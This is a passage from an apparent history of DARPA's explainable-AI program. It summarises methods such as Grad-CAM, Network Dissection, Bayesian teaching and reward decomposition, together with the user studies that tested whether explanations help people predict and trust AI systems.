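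Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass, while RISE needs thousands of runs. However, the averaging in step 3 loses information, because a unit that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another may get a weight near zero. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for existing methods.

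Grad-CAM's maps helped researchers find a fault in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network was right on 82 percent of new images, but the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, which came from a search engine, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

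The EQUAS team also used explanations to improve VQA systems. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, the team's 2021 retrospective by Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, describes a project in which people marked the important regions in 6 percent of the training images, and the team trained the network to rely on those regions. Its accuracy was 46.7 percent on a test that penalizes guessing from the question alone, compared with 41.2 percent for earlier methods built on the same network.

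The Texas group began with Wu and Mooney's *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018), which linked written reasons to parts of the image. A later method compared the reasons for competing answers before choosing one, which raised the accuracy of two VQA systems by 4.5 and 1.2 percentage points.

### Naming a unit

A Grad-CAM map shows where the evidence is but doesn't name it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presented a way of naming units in April 2017, the month before the program started. Bau and his coauthor Antonio Torralba, both at MIT, joined the EQUAS team.

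The method needs images in which people have labeled each region. Bau and colleagues merged several collections into one with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. They then tested each unit:

1. They ran the network on all the images and recorded the unit's feature maps.
2. They set a threshold that the unit exceeded at only 0.5 percent of all positions.
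3. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold.
4. They compared the marked regions with the labeled regions for every concept and named the unit after the best match.

The score for a match is the "intersection over union":

IoU = pixels in both the marked and the labeled regions / pixels in either

Both counts cover the whole collection of images. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04.

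For example, suppose a unit's marked regions contain 1,000 pixels, the collection has 3,000 airplane pixels, and 300 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 300 = 3,700 pixels, so the score is 300 / 3,700, or 0.08, and the unit is an airplane detector. The same unit might overlap with 600 of 20,000 sky pixels. That is twice the overlap, but the score is only 600 / 20,400, or 0.03, because the unit is inactive on most sky pixels.

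The threshold of 0.04 is low. In this example, 154 shared pixels would meet it, so 85 percent of the marked area could be something other than airplanes. A unit can also score low for a harmless reason, such as marking only the tails of airplanes. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Raters also judged whether each unit's name fit the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active patches highlighted. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of names that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable, 194 of 256 in the last layer.

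In a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted those 194 units into 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colors and 8 for materials. In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable units responded to colors or textures.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed the outputs of the 256 units by a random rotation, which later layers can undo exactly. The network could therefore classify as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80 percent. This result is relevant to DARPA's chart of performance against explainability because it shows that two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their units people can name.

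### Switching units off and on

A good match shows that a unit is active where airplanes are, but the network might not use that unit when it classifies the image. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units did.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured the damage separately for each class. Their network, VGG-16, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. One unit detected airplanes, although no training label mentioned them. Applying a threshold to its output identified airplanes in a different set of photographs with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared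 with 50 percent by chance.

The researchers switched units off by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network. The table gives the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where chance is 50 percent, and at choosing among all 365 classes, where chance is 0.27 percent.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
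| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing 20 units nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but hardly changed its overall accuracy, which would explain why such units had looked unimportant when judged by overall accuracy. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes.

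This is better evidence of what a network relies on than a plausible sentence or a heat map, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result. But units that mattered to only one class, or to no class, matched named concepts less well, so an explanation that only names concepts would leave out part of the network's calculation.

Bau and colleagues ran similar tests on image generators, networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures. In a generator of outdoor church scenes, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors only in sensible places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky or on a tree.

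In later work, the EQUAS team let users edit a generator's rules. After a user marked a few examples, the program changed one layer so that, for instance, trees grew from the top of every tower. Researchers have since extended the naming of units to other parts of a network, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers combinations of neurons as well as single ones.

### Predicting what the system will do

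The experiments on users mostly tested heat maps, text and related questions, not explanations built from named units. Georgia Tech ran one of the first, reported in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), with 280 people recruited online. Each person saw 100 images with the same question, such as "What room is this?" Some guessed whether the system would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer. The first 50 images were for practice and the last 50 counted.

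After each practice guess, some participants learned what the system had done. Some also saw an explanation, which was an attention map, a Grad-CAM map or a chart showing the system's confidence in its top five answers but not the answers themselves.

| Method | Success or failure | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the best fixed guess | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
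| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The best fixed guess at the system's exact answer to a question is its most common answer to that question. Feedback helped participants a lot because they noticed patterns, such as the system answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed. Explanations made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small neural network that received the question and the map predicted the system's failures with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent when it received ordinary image features instead of the map. The network had far more examples to learn from than the participants did. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the task themselves.

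SRI and UC San Diego got a more favorable result. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) had 90 people predict, over 10,513 trials, whether a system would answer correctly. A control group of 15 saw only the image and the question. Five other groups of 15 saw attention maps, highlighted objects, labels and text, a map they could redraw, or all of these. After each prediction, everyone learned the correct answer and the system's answer.

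People predicted better with explanations, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. People who found an explanation more helpful predicted better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others, and some participants said in interviews that there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

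People could also learn which kinds of question a system handles well. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested two systems that were best at questions about actions and worst at counting. The newer one was right on 88 percent of action questions and 60 percent of counting questions. Participants saw 100 answers and repeatedly ranked the system's performance on four types of question. By the end, attention maps had raised the correlation between their rankings and the true order from 0.61 to 0.92 for the newer system. The increase for the older system, from 0.76 to 0.81, was not significant. Each group had only 10 people.

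### Finding an image with the system's help

*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations in a game based on Twenty Questions. SRI's system picked a secret image from a set of similar ones, and the player asked it questions to work out which one it had picked. Since the system made mistakes, the player had to decide which answers to believe.

In the first version, about 60 people in six teams could give up extra points to get explanations. They won 47 percent of the games in which they used explanations and 28 percent of the others. Practice may explain part of this difference, because players chose to get explanations in 61 percent of the earlier games and 91 percent of the later ones.

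The second version had better controls. Sixty-nine people played 1,469 games with five images each, and most players alternated between sessions with one type of explanation and sessions without it. The table shows how often they won.

| Explanation | Sessions without it | Sessions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Related questions | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |

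The "related questions" explanation showed the system's answers to five questions similar to the player's. If the system answered "skateboarder" but got the related questions wrong, the player had reason to doubt it. This type of explanation helped most, and attention maps alone had no significant effect. Ray and colleagues suggest that text is easier to read than a heat map and that consistency is a slightly better sign of a correct answer. Related questions also show more of the system's behavior, much as feedback did at Georgia Tech.

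Explanations that independent raters judged wrong lowered the players' chances. But in games where most of the system's answers were wrong, players did significantly better if they saw at least one sound explanation.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differed. At Georgia Tech, participants could only record a guess when they doubted the system, whereas players in SRI's game could ask another question. When people rank types of question, their errors about single images can cancel out over 100 trials. Explanations helped a lot in the Berkeley team's test, where they often gave away the system's answer.

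Feedback also matters. Georgia Tech's participants saw one question 50 times with feedback, so they could learn the system's tendencies without an explanation. SRI used 3,969 image-question pairs and left out yes-or-no and counting questions. Past results were probably less useful in SRI's study, so an explanation could add more.

A system's error rate also limits the average benefit of explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations raise users' correct predictions from 50 to 65 percent when the system is wrong and change nothing when it is right. If the system is wrong 40 percent of the time, the overall gain is 6 percentage points. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, the gain is 1.5 points, though the errors users catch may still be important.

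The EQUAS team gave about 200 people a short list of written rules about a VQA system, for example that it almost always fails when it has to read letters or numbers. People with the rules correctly predicted whether the system would succeed 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for about 200 people without them. The difference was statistically significant, but Georgia Tech's study, which divided 280 participants among two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, could easily have missed an effect of this size.

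EQUAS explanations had a larger effect when they taught people about the world instead of the system. Participants learned to tell similar bird species apart. After a mistake, some saw which region of one bird would have to change for the classifier to label the bird as the other species. This group later identified 78.8 percent of new birds correctly from memory, compared with 74.3 percent for those shown Grad-CAM maps and 71.1 percent for those shown no explanation.

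Ferguson and colleagues concluded that fixed explanations had limited, mostly positive effects, and the team turned to explanations that users could act on, with mixed early results. When people chose among five routes that a navigation program proposed, the program's score for following instructions rose from 60.2 to 69.0 percent. When people tried to correct an image detector by picking out a misleading feature, they chose the right one 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, but their mistakes canceled almost all the benefit. In SRI's study, people who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other groups that saw explanations, but their predictions were less accurate.

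## 2018 to 2021: explaining by examples and by simpler models

The question-answering teams mostly explained an answer by pointing to parts of an image. Four other teams, led by Rutgers University, Carnegie Mellon University, Texas A&M University and the University of Texas at Dallas, based their explanations on a model's training data or on a more readable substitute for all or part of the model.

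### Bayesian teaching

The Rutgers group, led by Patrick Shafto, treated explanation as a kind of teaching. In its method, Bayesian teaching, a program searches the training data for examples that would lead a learner to the conclusion the AI system reached. If the system made a mistake, the examples should lead the learner to the same mistake.

The program chooses a set of examples with this probability:

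P(examples | conclusion) = P_L(conclusion | examples) × P(examples) / (sum of the same product over all candidate sets)

P_L is the probability that the learner reaches the system's conclusion after seeing the examples. P(examples) represents any prior preference among sets of examples, for instance for small sets, and cancels out if there is none.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied the method to ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers on which the Berkeley team had tested RISE. In one case, the classifier labels a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. The program has to find training images of barns and flagpoles that make this answer predictable. Its model of the learner compares how well the photograph fits each category's examples:

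P_L(flagpole) = fit with flagpole examples / (fit with flagpole examples + fit with barn examples)

Suppose that the barn example is already fixed and the program has two candidates for the flagpole example. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Fit with flagpole example | Fit with barn example | P_L(flagpole) | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagpole on an empty lawn | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25 | 0.25 / 1.15 = 0.22 |
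| Flagpole on the roof of a house | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.90 / 1.15 = 0.78 |

The program favors the picture with the flagpole on the roof. The picture with the flagpole on the lawn shows a flagpole more clearly, but it would lead the learner to answer "barn". That is the correct label, but this classifier gives a different one, so the learner would fail to predict its answer.

In the experiments, each set had two images from each category. That allowed about 100 billion possible sets per photograph, so the software searched only about a million of them. The calculations used a modified copy of the classifier in place of a human learner, so the method works only to the extent that people judge resemblance the way that network does.

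The same calculation can select pixels instead of whole images, which produces a heat map. Yang and colleagues show that this procedure is mathematically equivalent to RISE.

### Belief projection

The Rutgers group suspected that people who know little about an AI system assume it will make the same judgments they do. The group called this belief projection. For example, someone who sees a barn expects the classifier to answer "barn", and so fails to foresee its mistakes.

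In the main experiment, 631 people recruited online each saw 150 images and guessed which of two categories the classifier had chosen. The classifier was wrong on 100 of the images, and participants never learned whether they had guessed correctly. The researchers assigned each participant to one of 15 combinations of category names, examples and heat maps. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw both heat maps and well-chosen examples.

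| Correct predictions | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |

A person who recognized every image and assumed the classifier did too would score 100 percent in the first row and 0 in the second. The control group tended strongly toward this assumption. Explanations weakened the tendency, but participants who had them still predicted the classifier's mistakes less often than a coin toss would have.

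As with the question-answering systems, the overall gain depends on how often the classifier errs, but here it can become a loss. If the rates in the table held for other mixes of images, explanations would improve predictions overall only when the classifier was wrong more than about 36 percent of the time. If it was wrong 10 percent of the time, correct predictions would fall from 80 to 75 percent.

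Heat maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers, probably because the maps often highlighted odd parts of the image. Examples from the training data made no significant difference on average, but people who saw well-chosen examples were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers than people whose examples ranged from helpful to misleading.

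Participants predicted the classifier's correct answers better, and its errors worse, when the two categories were more familiar, as measured by how easily raters thought they could tell them apart. This was further evidence that participants projected their own judgments onto the classifier.

### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

Rutgers then worked with GE Healthcare on a system that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Turek told the National Academies in 2021 that collapsed lungs are a common battlefield injury.

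Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tested the explanations on seven radiology residents and one medical student. The classifier estimated the probability that each pixel showed a collapsed lung, then answered yes or no depending on how many pixels had a high probability. Bayesian teaching selected four training X-rays to accompany each new one: a collapsed lung and a healthy lung that the classifier had identified correctly, a false alarm and a missed case. Heat maps showed the pixel probabilities.

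In the first part of the experiment, participants diagnosed eight X-rays, looked at the examples and heat maps, and predicted the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays. On average, participants predicted six of its eight answers correctly, and their predictions still followed its answers after the researchers controlled for each participant's own diagnosis.

This result is weak evidence about whether explanations help, because nobody did the task without them. The heat map also displayed the numbers from which the classifier computed its answer, so a bright patch revealed much of that answer.

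In the second part, participants saw the classifier's answers for 16 more X-rays and decided whether they would certify it for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Folke and colleagues interpret the difference as appropriate trust, but the decisions mostly followed whether the participant agreed with the diagnosis. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants cited their agreement with the classifier as a reason, which suggests that they had misread the X-ray too. Doctors who saw no explanations could have produced the same pattern by relying only on their own readings. Adding the four examples to the heat map made no reliable difference.

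In a few answers, participants did reason from the explanations. Some refused to certify a correct diagnosis because the classifier had found the problem in the wrong part of the lung, or because it had done badly on patients with earlier surgery. The study had eight participants, too few to show how common such reasoning is.

### Predicting how people read a heat map

For heat maps, the Rutgers group built the kind of predictive model that DARPA had asked of the psychology team. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare a heat map with the one they would have drawn themselves. A person who wonders whether a classifier chose "toaster" or "quill" considers where the evidence for each would be, and favors the answer whose evidence looks more like the map:

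P(answer | map) ∝ P(answer) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

P(answer) is what people expect before they see the map, and belief projection largely determines this expectation. Similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the classifier's map matches the average of the maps people drew for that answer. The constant λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against an answer.

For example, suppose people give "toaster" a probability of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2 before they see the map. The map's similarity to the human drawings is 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.9 for "quill", and λ is 5. The weights are 0.8 × exp(−3.5) = 0.024 and 0.2 × exp(−0.5) = 0.121. The probability of "quill" rises to 0.121 / 0.145, or about 0.83. (The two objects come from a case in the paper, but the numbers are invented.)

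The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They used 89 images, 59 of which the classifier had misclassified. Forty-one people predicted the classifier's answers without an explanation, and their predictions supplied the starting probabilities. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the important regions for the two possible answers to each image. The researchers then tested how well the theory predicted the guesses of another 46 people, who saw the classifier's heat maps.

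The data supported all six hypotheses. Without explanations, people expected the classifier to be right on 73 percent of the images. Heat maps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and slightly lowered it when the classifier was right. The theory reproduced this pattern even though its formula contains no information about whether the classifier was right. It also predicted people's guesses better than three alternatives: one that ignored the map, one that measured similarity pixel by pixel, and one in which greater similarity did not always count in an answer's favor.

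Across images, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's accuracy. Yang and colleagues had not preregistered that analysis, and part of the match may come from the control group's guesses, which are the theory's starting point. Still, this is a large improvement on the learner model in the group's earlier study. They acknowledge that its predictions correlated only weakly with human judgments.

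On 33 of the 89 images, heat maps made people's predictions less accurate. According to the theory, this can happen even when the map is accurate. If a classifier reaches the right answer from evidence that a person would not have chosen, the map will suggest that the classifier was wrong.

Developers cannot yet use the theory to avoid experiments on people, because someone must draw the regions for every image. The researchers suggest generating approximate drawings automatically. They tested the theory only on image classification and expect that text and tables would need a different measure of similarity.

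### Tracing behavior to the training data

Bayesian teaching selects examples for their effect on the user, so an example it picks may have had almost no influence on the model during training. Carnegie Mellon looked for examples that had influenced the model. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how the model's decision would change if one example had counted slightly less in training. Measuring this influence directly would mean removing each example in turn and retraining the model to see whether its decision changes, which would take far too long.

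According to Gunning and Aha, Carnegie Mellon improved on the usual influence functions so that its system could identify which parts of the training data most affected a reinforcement-learning agent's policy. They give no results from users. Turek reported that a person using one of Carnegie Mellon's explanation tools detected tampering with classifiers better than automated systems alone did.

### Mimic learning and fake news

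Texas A&M's main method, mimic learning, resembles the strategy that DARPA called model induction. A deep network, the teacher, learns from the training data. A simpler model, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. These outputs are probabilities, so they carry more information than the labels in the data. For example, two stories may both be labeled "fake", but if the teacher gives one a 0.55 probability of being fake and the other 0.98, the student can learn that the first is a borderline case.

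*XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a detector of false political claims. The student was a set of 80 decision trees, which showed how much the speaker, subject, context and other attributes contributed to a prediction. Users could also follow a claim's path through each tree, which is easy for one tree, though few people would do it for all 80. Two other models analyzed the claim's wording. In tests with 147 people, explanations helped users predict the system's behavior but slowed them down.

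*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's larger experiment with a later version. Participants reviewed news stories, half of them fake, and had to share 12 that they believed were true. The researchers kept data from 201 people. Some worked without the AI system, some saw only its predictions, and the others also saw explanations: a heat map of keywords, the importance of related articles and sources, or both.

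Of the stories people shared, 68 percent were true without the system and 75 percent were true with the system and all its explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve on the predictions alone or significantly help people guess the system's output.

The clearest effect came from the keyword heat maps, which reduced trust. People who saw them agreed with the system 51 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped users avoid overtrusting a system whose reasoning made little sense. However, the researchers had set the system's accuracy at 75 percent, and every group underestimated it. People who saw predictions alone estimated it at 53 percent on average, and those with keyword maps at 46 percent. The maps therefore made existing undertrust worse. Users had good reason to dislike a detector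 that judged news by its keywords, but in this experiment they would have done better to follow it.

The keyword group's results also show that two measures of a mental model can conflict. When asked how the system reasoned, 64 percent of the group mentioned keywords, compared with 18 percent of people who saw only predictions. But the keyword group scored lowest of all at guessing the system's next answer.

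### Cooking videos and false explanations

The Dallas team worked with videos of people preparing food. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers questions about such videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. A neural network labels the actions, objects and locations in each frame, with some errors. A second layer, a tractable probabilistic model, estimates the true labels from the network's labels and from what usually happens in nearby frames. "Tractable" means that a computer can calculate the probabilities efficiently, which is not true of many probabilistic models.

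The interface shows the relevant stretches of video, the probability of each action, object and location, and the three most likely combinations. If the system wrongly reports that someone cut an orange, a user might see that it gave the cutting a high probability but the orange a low one. Because these explanations describe only the second layer, they don't show why the neural network detected an orange.

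The added layer, the more explainable part of the system, reduced the share of wrong labels from 13.9 to 12.0 percent.

The team's experiment included a group that received bad explanations, a comparison the psychology team had found missing from earlier research. This group saw explanations that belonged to different questions, while another group saw the system's real explanations. A third group saw only the system's answers, and a fourth had no AI system. Everyone who saw the answers saw the same ones, and 80 percent were correct. False explanations made people perform worse and agree with the system less than accurate explanations or none did.

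People do not always notice a bad explanation, though. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that explanations can cause overtrust even when the explanation or the model is poor, and that AI experts are susceptible too. A mismatched video clip may be easier to recognize as wrong than a plausible number.

### First impressions

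The Dallas team also studied how a user's early experience with a system affects later reliance on it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked people to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules. Participants searched cooking videos with the system's help and could watch any video themselves. Everyone checked the same rules, but some began with rules that depended on things the system did well, and others with rules that depended on things it did badly. Within each group, only some people saw explanations.

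People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors in the task, but they formed a more accurate picture of what it could do. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they checked more for themselves, though they underestimated the system.

This result complicates the program's central idea that a better mental model leads to better performance and more appropriate trust, because the people with the better mental model of the system's abilities did worse at the task. In an earlier experiment that the team summarizes in its 2020 paper, the order in which people saw right and wrong answers affected their mental models and performance more than explanations did. Developers can design explanations, but they usually have little control over whether a new user starts with questions that the system gets right.

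## 2018 to 2021: explaining game-playing agents

A game-playing agent makes a long series of decisions, and a move that looks bad may pay off several moves later. This makes its decisions harder to judge individually than an image classifier's answers. The operator in DARPA's call for proposals has to decide which tasks to delegate to a system that makes decisions in this way. Two teams studied this problem mainly with video games, where researchers can replay a decision or change the situation and run it again. Both teams had to change their plans. Oregon State University replaced its agent and then changed how people examined it, and Charles River Analytics found that its first agent's behavior had no sensible explanation.

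### Splitting a prediction by type of reward

Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate, for each possible action, the total reward that will follow, and take the action with the highest estimate. This estimate, the Q-value, shows a user which action the agent ranks first but gives no reason. Oregon State's remedy was reward decomposition. The designers sort rewards into types that mean something to people, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, and a separate neural network learns to predict the future reward of each type. With six types, the agent ranks its actions by the sum

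Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the action, and each term on the right is the prediction for one type. An interface can show the terms as a row of bars. Because the agent really does choose by this sum, the bars are not an approximation fitted afterward, as a LIME explanation is. They don't show why a network made a particular prediction, though.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the method in a simple game they built for the purpose. A tank sits among four objects and must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming friends or itself. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

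Suppose the tank can attack a large enemy fort or a small one. The numbers are invented, and the two reward types for towns and cities are zero.

| Predicted future points | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 60 | 50 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 50 | 100 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −10 | −40 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −10 | −50 |
| Total | 90 | 60 |

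The totals show only that attacking the large fort would score 30 points more. According to the separate predictions, attacking the small fort would earn 40 more points from enemies but lose 70 more through harm to friends. A user might well wonder why attacking an enemy would harm friends.

The real agent never seemed to attack a friendly fort when it had another choice, yet its networks often predicted heavy losses from doing so. During training the agent had sometimes moved at random, which included attacking friends, and its predictions still reflected the penalties for those attacks. Only 8 of the study's 124 participants noticed the fault, and all 8 had seen reward bars. The participant with the highest-scoring description also worked out that the fault led the agent to choose the largest, healthiest target, because it would take more damage there and die before it had to attack its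 friends.

### Four groups and fourteen decisions

None of the 124 participants had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. One group saw no explanations, another saw heat maps, a third saw reward bars, and the last saw both. A program made the heat maps by altering one property of an object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each prediction changed.

At the end of a two-hour session, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored each description on four basic concepts worth 25 percent each, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. Only the group that saw both heat maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanations.

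Reward bars and heat maps seemed to draw participants' attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen heat maps. The heat map result is weak evidence, because about half of all participants saw heat maps.

Participants also predicted each of 14 decisions before they saw the explanation for it. No group got better at this during the session, and the results varied greatly from one decision to the next:

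- At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little for an explanation to add.
- At some decisions that went against people's intuitions, every group did no better than random guessing among the four objects. At one of these, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong.
- At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best.

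Anderson and colleagues attribute the last result to information overload. At one of the three decisions, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. A participant with both kinds of explanation tried to weigh the agent's health, the objects' allegiance and the enemies' strength, and guessed wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Averaging all 14 decisions would have hidden most of this, because the effects cancel out.

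### An agent that looks ahead

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues later recalled, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, that these results led them to suspect that the problem lay in the agent itself. They thought people might be unable to form a coherent mental model of an agent that had no coherent model of its own. The tank's networks predicted points but not events, so a user could not see what was supposed to happen next.

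The team therefore built an agent that predicts events. It plays Tug-of-War, a custom game inside StarCraft II, in which two AI players fight along two lanes. Each round, a player spends its income on buildings that produce marines, banelings or immortals, three kinds of troops that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's two bases. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

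The agent chooses its purchases as follows:

1. A network ranks the possible purchases, and the program keeps the best 20.
2. The network does the same from the opponent's side, and the program keeps the 10 most promising replies.
3. Another network predicts the state of the game after each combination.
4. From each predicted state, the program looks one more round ahead in the same way, with fewer options.
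5. A third network estimates the chance of winning from each final state. The program then works backward, assuming that the opponent will make its best reply, and picks the purchase with the best result.

The explanation is a diagram of part of this search. It includes predictions that a user can check a round later, such as the opponent buying two marines.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) compared this diagram with a version that listed only the possible purchases and their values, which is all an agent without a model of the future could show. Eleven people used each version. The researchers counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the explanation. People with the full diagram made 48, and the others made 20. Ten of the 11 people with the full diagram made at least one, compared with 5 of the 11 others.

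People with the short version complained about the agent's strategy, for instance that it had not spent all its money, while some people with the full diagram caught false predictions, such as the wrong number of marines.

This result is encouraging, but the study didn't test the team's suspicion about the first agent because it compared two displays of the same agent. The researchers used the look-ahead agent for both groups so that everyone saw the same moves, and hid the deeper part of its search from one group. People who see more also have more to comment on, and a count of statements doesn't show how many were correct.

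A detailed diagram can also mislead people. In an earlier study with 11 people, several were certain they knew the agent's long-term plan, though the agent looked only two states ahead. In the comparison, the researchers recorded the screens of 21 people. Ten of them only moved around the diagram and zoomed, so they saw only the part that the designers had chosen to display first.

### After-Action Review for AI

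Oregon State's researchers concluded that users had to understand the agent and also invent a method for studying it. The team supplied a method by adapting the After-Action Review, a debriefing procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s for soldiers after training. Khanna and colleagues, also at Oregon State, cite a combined analysis of 61 studies that found benefits from such reviews of human performance.

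In the Army's version, a leader guides a group through a discussion of its own performance. In After-Action Review for AI, one person assesses an agent, with help from a facilitator or a program:

1. The facilitator explains the domain and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. Before a decision, the assessor says what should happen.
4. After watching, the assessor describes what did happen.
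5. The assessor says why it happened, and examines the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor says what they would change and, in the original version, whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons about the agent.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. Asking assessors for their expectation first is meant to stop them from passively accepting whatever the agent does. All 22 people in the comparison of diagrams had already used a version of this procedure, so that study could not show whether it helped.

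In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran that test with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They all watched the Tug-of-War agent lose a game, saw the same explanations, and looked for problems in its reasoning at two decisions. The explanations contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two immortals in the next round, although the opponent had a single building that could produce only one per round. The faults had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in trial runs rarely spotted them.

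Recall is the share of the ten faults that a person found, and precision is the share of a person's reports that identified one of them. Someone who filed 12 reports and found three faults would have a recall of 3/10, or 30 percent, and a precision of 3/12, or 25 percent. (The real scoring also gave partial credit.)

| Average per person | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
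| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The rise in precision matters because people who file more reports usually find more faults but also raise more false alarms. Khanna and colleagues write that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and average recall was about three times as high with the review.

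Even with the review, people missed most of the faults, and more than four fifths of their reports did not identify a fault. The two-hour limit probably contributed. The review group also spent significantly more time on the task, and its software had other features, such as labels for grouping similar problems and a requirement to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The experiment can't separate the effects of the questions, the extra time and these features. It also doesn't measure the value of the explanations, because everyone had them.

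DARPA was impressed enough to extend the team's funding by a year, according to Alan Fern, one of the team's leaders, in AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022). By then the researchers had come to think of explanation as a form of education.

### The agent that had memorized its game

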